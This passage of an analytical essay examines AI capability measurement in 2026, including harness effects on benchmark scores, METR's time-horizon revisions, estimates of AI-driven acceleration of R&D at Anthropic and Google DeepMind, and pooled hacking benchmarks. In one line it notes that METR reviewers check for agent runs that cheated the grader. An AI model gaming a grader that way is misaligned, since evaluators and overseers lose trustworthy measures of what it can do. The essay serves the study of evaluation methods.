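The simplest remedy is to test every model in one fixed harness. This gives a clean ranking, but only for that harness. In the table from *When Agents Fail*, the winner depends on whether the models run in Codex CLI or OpenCode. A fixed harness can also become outdated, as apparently happened when CORE-Agent's detailed instructions were used with a stronger model.

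Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest choosing a harness according to the purpose of the test. To predict how models will perform in practice, testers should use the harness that people will use. To find out the most a model can do, they should try several harnesses and take the best result. The second method needs repeated runs or fresh tasks to avoid the winner's curse.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every published score carry a "harness card" with seven headings, including the tools, the handling of long histories, the rules for retrying and stopping, and the checks before submission. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, offers a similar vocabulary of 12 dimensions, drawn from the source code of coding agents. A card would take almost no effort to fill in and would let readers see when a comparison is unequal.

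The card can't show how much the inequality matters. The minimal and full harnesses in the three-by-three experiment differ in about 20 listed settings, and nobody could work out from two cards which settings produced the gain. The experiment doesn't show this either, because it changed the settings in bundles. The card also has no explicit entry for memory or processor limits, which changed Terminal-Bench scores by six points. It needs exact version numbers, since popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite.

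Of these remedies, only a grid of models and harnesses measures how much each contributed. The whole three-by-three experiment cost only about $216, but other benchmarks are far more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on one set of web tasks would cost $20,000. Liu and Han add that every harness comparison should include a rerun of the same combination, because the other cells of the grid are hard to interpret without one.

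A reasonable compromise would be to rank all models in one fixed harness and use the grid, with reruns, only for comparisons that support an important claim. A grid of two models and two harnesses is enough to check an announcement, as in the worked example with scores of 50 and 65.

### Models trained with their own harness

A grid relies on testers being able to move a model between harnesses without changing what they are measuring. This assumption is weaker when a company develops the model and the harness together. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues describe how Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code by reinforcement learning, then adjust Claude Code to the resulting model. They can't show that this explains Claude Code's high scores on CORE-Bench.

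Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the base models' scores varied far less. Testing the fine-tuned models in their own harness would therefore overestimate how well they do elsewhere, and testing them in an unfamiliar one would underestimate what they can do in their own.

The effect looks smaller in the commercial products that Liu and Han tested. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored no higher in Claude Code than in other harnesses. On the larger set, it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, with a plausible range from zero to four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three. These companies may have trained their models in several harnesses, or the skills may carry over well from one harness to another.

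In a grid, the benefit of joint training appears as part of the interaction. The grid can measure the interaction but can't show what caused it, because a model may suit a harness through training or by accident. Separating the two would require a second copy of the model trained the same way but without that harness, which usually only the developer could make.

A firm that plans to build a model into its own software needs a result from a harness that the developer didn't train the model on. *When Agents Fail* recommends such tests and suggests training models on the same tasks in several harnesses. But a model that works in many harnesses may still score better in some than in others. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview finished 91% to 94% of its runs properly in each of the four harnesses, averaged over four benchmarks, but its score on LOCA-Bench ranged from 21% to 51% depending on the harness.

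## 2025 and 2026: changes of test suite and the time-horizon trend

METR compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex by measuring each agent's time horizon. METR introduced this measure in March 2025, and it has become the best-known indicator of how fast AI agents are improving. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's time-horizon chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development.

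Readers of the chart mostly care about its slope, which shows how quickly the horizon doubles. During 2026 METR changed the tasks, the testing platform and the statistics behind the chart. Any of these changes can alter the slope even if the models stay the same.

### From human working time to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which works roughly like this:

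1. METR collects tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite of early 2026 had 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to 30 hours.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times, so it relies on an expert's estimate.
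3. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs that cheated the grader.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit has two parameters for each model. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is two hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 30-minute tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Since these two parameters determine the whole curve, doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

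Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. An agent with that horizon solves two-hour tasks about 50% of the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

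### Which errors bend the slope

Suppose the measured horizon is the true horizon multiplied by some error. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(measured) = log(true) + log(error)

A constant error therefore moves the whole line up or down and leaves its slope alone. An error that grows over time adds its own growth to the slope. In the table below, true horizons start at ten minutes and double every six months:

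| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon (minutes) | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 6 months |
| Measured, always twice too high | 20 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 | 6 months |
| Measured, elicitation adds a factor of 1.3 a year | 10 | 52 | 270 | 1,406 | 5 months |

In the last row, testers find better prompts and harnesses every year, which multiplies the measured horizon by an extra 1.3 a year. The true horizon grows by a factor of 4 a year, so the measured one grows by a factor of 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 and doubles every 12 / log₂(5.2), or about 5.0, months. After three years the measured horizon is 2.2 times the true one.

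Five months is still the right figure for how fast complete systems are improving, but a report that credits all of that growth to the models is relabeling it.

A constant error also shifts the date a forecast gives for a milestone. If horizons were ten times too high, every milestone would appear 3.3 doublings too early, which is about 20 months at this pace. With a drifting error, the forecast would be further off for each later milestone.

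### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its estimates. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, a platform it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

It then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. This makes the revision a natural experiment, because a difference between a model's old and new horizons must come from the measurement. For seven of these models, METR's table gives both figures:

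| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time fell. The growth rate, which is the inverse of the doubling time, rose by about 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8.

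METR drew its old and new lines through slightly different sets of models, but that doesn't explain the change in slope. When a line is fitted through only the seven models in the table, placed at their release dates, the time horizon doubles every 174 days with the old estimates and every 138 days with the new ones, which is again a 26% difference in growth.

The same calculation shows that about three quarters of the change in slope comes from the two versions of GPT-4, and only a quarter from the five 2025 models. Progress looked faster mainly because METR lowered its estimates for two 2023 models.

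METR notes that the new doubling time falls just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one, some of them updated. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things, and it considers the new suite better.

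The revision's effect on the trend is easy to mistake for faster AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, called the faster estimates the most relevant part and started from METR's old figure of one doubling every seven months. Comparing that figure with the new one of 131 days changes the period as well as the test suite, because the old figure covers 2019 to 2025 and the new one starts in 2023. Of the resulting rise from 1.9 to 2.8 doublings a year, about 0.6 comes from the revision and about 0.3 from the later start, which may reflect a real acceleration.

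### New tasks or a new platform?

METR changed the tasks and the platform together, so the seven pairs of estimates can't separate the two effects. But METR also ran three models in all four combinations, which fills in the two-by-two grid for each (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
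| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. A Shapley decomposition that averages multiplicative factors instead of points over both orders of the changes attributes a 37% increase to the tasks and an 8% decrease to the platform. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed. For GPT-4o, changing either the tasks or the platform alone cut the horizon from 9.2 minutes to about six, so the two changes share the credit about equally, although METR rounded the figures for the new tasks to whole minutes.

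METR also compared the platforms task by task, using the old tasks and five models. This paired comparison is sensitive because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, perhaps because its harness or prompts suited them. The other three models showed no significant difference.

METR concludes that the platform caused a relatively small share of the changes. This seems right for most models' horizons but less certain for the slope, because the oldest of the five models had the largest drop in the switch from Vivaria to Inspect. On the old tasks, the trend fitted to all five models has a doubling time of 122 days on Vivaria and 105 days on Inspect, and GPT-4o accounts for most of the difference. But METR had run the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks while still using Vivaria, so the platform can't explain that model's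 35% fall. The new tasks, along with some random variation between runs, probably account for most of the steeper trend.

### The March 2026 correction

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit itself. The program was supposed to choose h and β so that the observed successes and failures were as probable as possible. Instead it had maximized

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The extra term is a regularization penalty, which keeps estimates from becoming extreme. Here it penalized steep curves and made every model's curve a little too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so its curve is fitted mainly to high success rates. A flatter curve through the same success rates falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For weak models, the effect is reversed and the estimated horizon is too short.

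According to METR, the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. This drifting error was small. Suppose it grew steadily from zero in early 2023 to its largest size three years later. The uncorrected horizons would then be 1.25 times the corrected ones, a difference of about a third of a doubling. At one doubling every 131 days, horizons would double more than eight times over those three years, so the error would have made the measured growth about 4% faster.

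The same note examines other choices that matter most for the newest models. METR uses Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, as its main example:

- When METR pretended that the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours. Perfect results on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% sooner.
- Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell by 40%, to about seven hours. The cause was mostly four machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
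- Human times are noisy, and about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the estimated true time. The longest times in a noisy collection are likely to be overestimates. METR added more noise, watched the horizon rise, and extrapolated backward to a suite without noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible.

A 30% reduction matters a lot for estimating what Opus 4.6 can do, but less for the trend. If the reduction were 30% for the newest model and shrank steadily to zero for the models of early 2023, growth would be about 6% slower. Even the 60% reduction would slow growth by only about 16%, which is less than the January revision had increased it.

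### Token budgets

METR also does not test every model under identical settings. Before each evaluation, it tries the new model on a few development tasks, chooses a harness and fixes avoidable failures. After the runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens. This is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but the harness and token limit may differ between old and new points on the chart as a result.

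If a newer model has a larger token budget, some of its lead may come from the extra computation, depending on whether the older model could have used those tokens. A model from 2023 that gets stuck after a few steps would gain little from more tokens, while one that was making slow progress might have finished. Checking this requires a run of the older model with the larger budget, which is missing.

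Keeping the token limit fixed could cause the opposite error. Long tasks usually need more tokens, so a limit that was generous in 2023 could hold back a model in 2026 and make the trend look too flat. METR found that four times as many tokens barely helped Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which suggests that the limit was adequate in that setup. But this result covers only one model and doesn't show whether older models would have gained from more tokens.

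Improvements in elicitation would have to lengthen measured horizons by a factor of about 1.9 every year to explain the whole difference between doubling times of 196 and 131 days. METR's harness comparison shows no sign of such a large effect, although it compared harnesses from the same period, not from different years.

### Two re-analyses in late 2026

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian also questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never fell as human time rose. The fitted curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases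 and look the same on the chart.

To check their version, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the families left out. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two methods gave nearly the same results.

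All four GPT-4 figures in the January table, old and new, fall between two and 30 minutes. In that range, human completion time is a weak indicator of difficulty, which may be why changing the tasks moved those estimates so much. This is also a reason for caution about the steeper slope, since most of the change in slope came from the GPT-4 estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. The fit that produces the horizons does not use release dates, so it does not force the points onto a rising line. They also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, those abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on this suite, even where the labels in minutes are unreliable.

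In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in human completion times matter. METR treats each time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess, and leaves out people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through to the horizons and doubling times.

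| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adding the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| A systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Any variation in the analysis | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

This pattern is expected on a logarithmic scale, where errors that change all human times by a similar factor can more than double a horizon but barely change the slope.

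The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test. The human times for long tasks would then be too short, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. The noise that METR studied has the opposite effect, because it makes the longest tasks look longer than they are.

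The 10% figure also covers only errors in human completion times. The January revision changed the tasks, and the doubling time fell by 21%. The trend is thus more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to errors in those times.

A well-measured past slope doesn't determine the future one. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss tried four growth curves on the version 1.1 data. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

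### Longer tasks in November 2026

By spring 2026, the suite was running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

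*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

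The new doubling time is about 110 days. Under version 1.1, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure could therefore look like a speed-up compared with the first or a slowdown compared with the second. A fair comparison would need the same period and the same models on both suites.

The longer suite also relies more on estimates of how long tasks take humans. Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimated, and even in January METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If experts overestimate the length of week-long tasks more than that of one-hour tasks, the error in the time horizon will grow as models complete longer tasks.

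Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for such long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among people, but a project that takes one person months usually splits into parts. A month-long project may be closer to several separate week-long tasks, and an agent that can do one of them might finish the project with good records and some coordination.

The tasks also have to be representative of other work. Faisal cites an estimate by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. By his estimate, the horizons for real tasks at an 80% success rate were about 16 and nine minutes, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. With a gap that large, anyone using the chart to predict performance at work would greatly overestimate real-world horizons. Yet if the ratio stayed constant, those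 horizons would double just as quickly as METR's. Whether such gains speed up AI research is a separate question, which METR studied inside a company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Why old models need new tests

A chart that mixes results from different test suites can create apparent growth or hide real growth. Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the time horizon of GPT-5 on the old suite (289 minutes against 138) and 1.5 times on the new one (320 against 214). Comparing the new figure for Opus 4.5 with the old one for GPT-5 would give a factor of 2.3, which would credit the model with a larger improvement than either suite shows.

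Running the old model on the new suite, as the January revision did for 14 models, prevents this mistake and shows how much the measurement changed. METR gives several reasons for not rerunning the other 19. Some were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. Others had been far behind the leading models when they came out, so new estimates would hardly have affected the trend.

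METR handled the gap by joining the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones for later models. In the resulting trend since 2019, the time horizon doubled every 196 days, the same as before. This match is less reassuring than it sounds, because the three earliest points were identical in both versions. If the new tasks had lowered those models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, the long trend would have become steeper too.

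METR also cannot use a single factor to convert the missing estimates for models that had not run both suites, because new horizons in the January table ranged from 0.42 to 1.55 times the old ones. The ratio also seems to depend on how capable the model is, so using one factor for every model could change the slope of the trend.

Companies withdraw old models to save computing power, and outsiders can't test them again after that. METR ran the new tasks on one GPT-4 version and on o1-preview before they were withdrawn. Models with downloadable weights remain available, so METR could run them on every future suite as fixed points of comparison. It has already tested several, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. Their results would show how a change of tasks affects models of similar strength, but the change may affect the strongest closed models differently.

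## 2026: explaining faster progress in AI research and hacking ability

METR's chart shows how fast AI agents are improving, but not why. In 2026 the reasons became important for safety policy. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, each generation could speed up the next, whereas progress that comes only from a company spending more on computing should slow when the spending does. The cause also matters for hacking ability, because restricting a new model achieves little if an older one can do the same work with better software around it.

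### From many benchmarks to one number

A capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so a plain average would favor models that took the easy ones. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together:

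expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If D is 150 and a is 0.1, a model at 160 scores 73%, one at 190 scores 98.2% and one at 200 scores 99.3%. Near the top, one percentage point corresponds to about ten points of ability, so an easy benchmark measures a strong model's ability imprecisely, and a small grading error can change the estimate a lot.

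Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that guessing gets zero and a perfect model gets one. For example, about 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers turned out to be faulty, so a score of 28.5% counts as 0.5. Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort.

A better harness on one benchmark out of dozens will barely move such an index. But if testers give newer models better harnesses or longer limits on most benchmarks, the fit assigns the whole gain to C, because the formula has no term for anything else.

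### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic used AECI to test whether its progress had sped up:

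1. It took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and dropped any model that didn't beat the previous best.
2. It chose a breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
3. It divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the index is rising twice as fast as before.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios of later to earlier slope from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. The later slope is more than twice as steep with the Opus 4.6 break because it covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

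Over such a short period, the estimated rate of progress depends as much on the dates as on the scores. A gain of eight points works out to 48 points a year if it took two months and 96 if it took one. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic also checked the test set by refitting the index without certain groups of benchmarks and models, and by replaying past releases to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It found the ratio relatively stable, but wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. The evidence supports an upward bend, but not any particular size.

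### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

The ratio mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved had confirmed in interviews that the AI models of the time gave them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

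It added that the slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show what the model will contribute to its successors. Staff had also reported several cases where the model seemed to have made a major discovery by itself. When Anthropic followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than reported, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan specified by a human.

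The last argument came from a survey of technical staff, whose average estimate was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that reaching two would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. If progress grows as productivity to the power x, then 40^x = 2, so x is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

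Other researchers use a much larger exponent, such as the x of 0.55 in a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. A fourfold gain in labor would then more than double software progress even without extra computing, since 4^0.55 is about 2.1. The same survey result can therefore be well below Anthropic's threshold or around it, depending on the exponent, although better software is only one part of overall progress.

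Greenblatt doubts the survey result itself. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he takes a fourfold speed-up to mean that Anthropic would gain as much from AI as it would if its technical staff did all their work, including meetings, four times as fast. He thinks this is very unlikely. METR (2026) had also found, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

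Anthropic was confident about the source of the gains it could identify, but it held its conclusion about the threshold with "less confidence than for any prior model". It did not rule out a larger training budget as a cause of the bend, or publish a version of the index with every model in the same harness. It could argue that AI assistance was not responsible without doing either, but it would have to do both to credit the whole bend to research.

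### Opus 4.7 fell back to the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. In the system card for Opus 4.7, the company fitted a line through its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the normal error.

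Mythos Preview may therefore have improved because of something specific to that model, such as a larger size, rather than a faster pace throughout the company. The result is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up research, because the model had hardly had time to contribute to Opus 4.7.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the slope ratio. Anthropic's rule leaves out Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. So if a large model raises the ratio, a later, smaller model that returns to the old trend can't lower it.

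### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

By autumn there were more models to examine, including some that Anthropic had not released. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

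METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. If the later slope were unchanged, an earlier slope about a third higher would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also considered the opposite problem,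 that overfitting to benchmarks had inflated the 1.9.

One rival explanation is that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but the unreleased internal ones can't. But a jump combined with faster progress afterward could still fit. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. Part of the 1.9 figure may therefore be a one-time gain, which would make it a poor guide to the next year.

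Epoch AI also warns that if an analyst records the best available model on each day, more frequent releases can make progress look faster even when the underlying ability grows at the same rate. METR avoided a related error by dating each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

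METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, for example, AI would account for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The 80% is a subjective estimate. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had made them quick to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, but METR gave these answers little weight.

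Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted material but could not always describe that material. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster.

These conclusions are compatible with the one Anthropic reached in April. Human researchers could have produced the jump at Mythos Preview, and AI could have become the main cause over the following six months. METR's judgment that other causes mattered more in late 2025 fits this order.

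News coverage simplified the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a factor of two. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from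 the models of July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Who gets credit for the extra experiments?

Training compute is what a company spends on teaching the final model. It also spends computing on experiments, and METR's finding about training doesn't settle whether that second budget grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it must have, because more productive researchers have more experiments worth running. The argument uses Greenblatt's model:

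software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and Anthropic also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, with a factor of about 1.46 from labor and 1.37 from compute. In logarithms, labor accounts for 55% of the increase. If a fifth of the total acceleration had other causes, as METR thinks, AI's share would be 0.8 × 55%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that the share is below half, and says the result doesn't depend on this exact equation.

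The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives rather than on a published record of its research compute. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made it more useful, AI caused some of the purchase, and no equation can settle how to credit that part. It should count toward AI when the question is what would have happened without AI, but toward compute when the question is whether limits on research compute would slow progress. Tadepalli counts it toward compute and so comes to favor such limits.

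### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it.

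One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind credited more compute and organizational investment. Those changes would explain a jump like the one at Mythos Preview without any help from AI. To confirm this, the company would need to train a version of Argon with the new methods and the old budget. Without such a run, crediting compute is open to the same objection as crediting AI.

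The two companies may have had different experiences. Their indexes contain different benchmarks, and an acceleration that began in late 2025 may be hard to see in an index with only a few later models. Google DeepMind's account also changed quickly. The News International reported that in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI helps a great deal but progress would have slowed without it, since progress can stay steady while its causes change.

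### Pooling the hacking tests

The dispute over hacking ability was about whether Mythos Preview was really a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into a hacking version of its index. Most of them test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software, and they count success in different ways:

| Benchmark | What counts as success |
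|---|---|
| Most of the benchmarks | Average result of a single attempt |
| Anthropic's smart-contract test | One success in eight attempts |
| OpenAI's hacking puzzles | One success in 12 attempts |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | One success in 16 attempts |

These differences would make a plain average misleading, but the index can handle them because it estimates a separate difficulty for each benchmark. Allowing 16 attempts on a benchmark makes it easier for every model. The method fails only when test conditions differ between models on the same benchmark.

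Epoch AI controlled for some such differences. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, it used only runs with a limit of 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had a lower limit but stopped improving long before reaching it. OpenAI had changed the setup of its puzzles after o3, so Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as separate tests. It also confirmed that the scores different companies reported on one private benchmark were comparable. For another company's test, it could not confirm any details beyond the published chart.

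Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. Because these intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is better established than the size of its lead over GPT-5.5.

Two measurement problems had made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look closer in ability than they were. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5 and had nearly the same name as the version Anthropic's partners received in April. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, and the gap became visible once newer, harder tests were available.

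The overall score in Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser needs a closer look because almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since repaired. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without them. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, so its advantage did not depend on those two flaws alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without them, apparently because it no longer spent time on flaws it could recognize but not exploit.

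### Finding flaws with a larger budget

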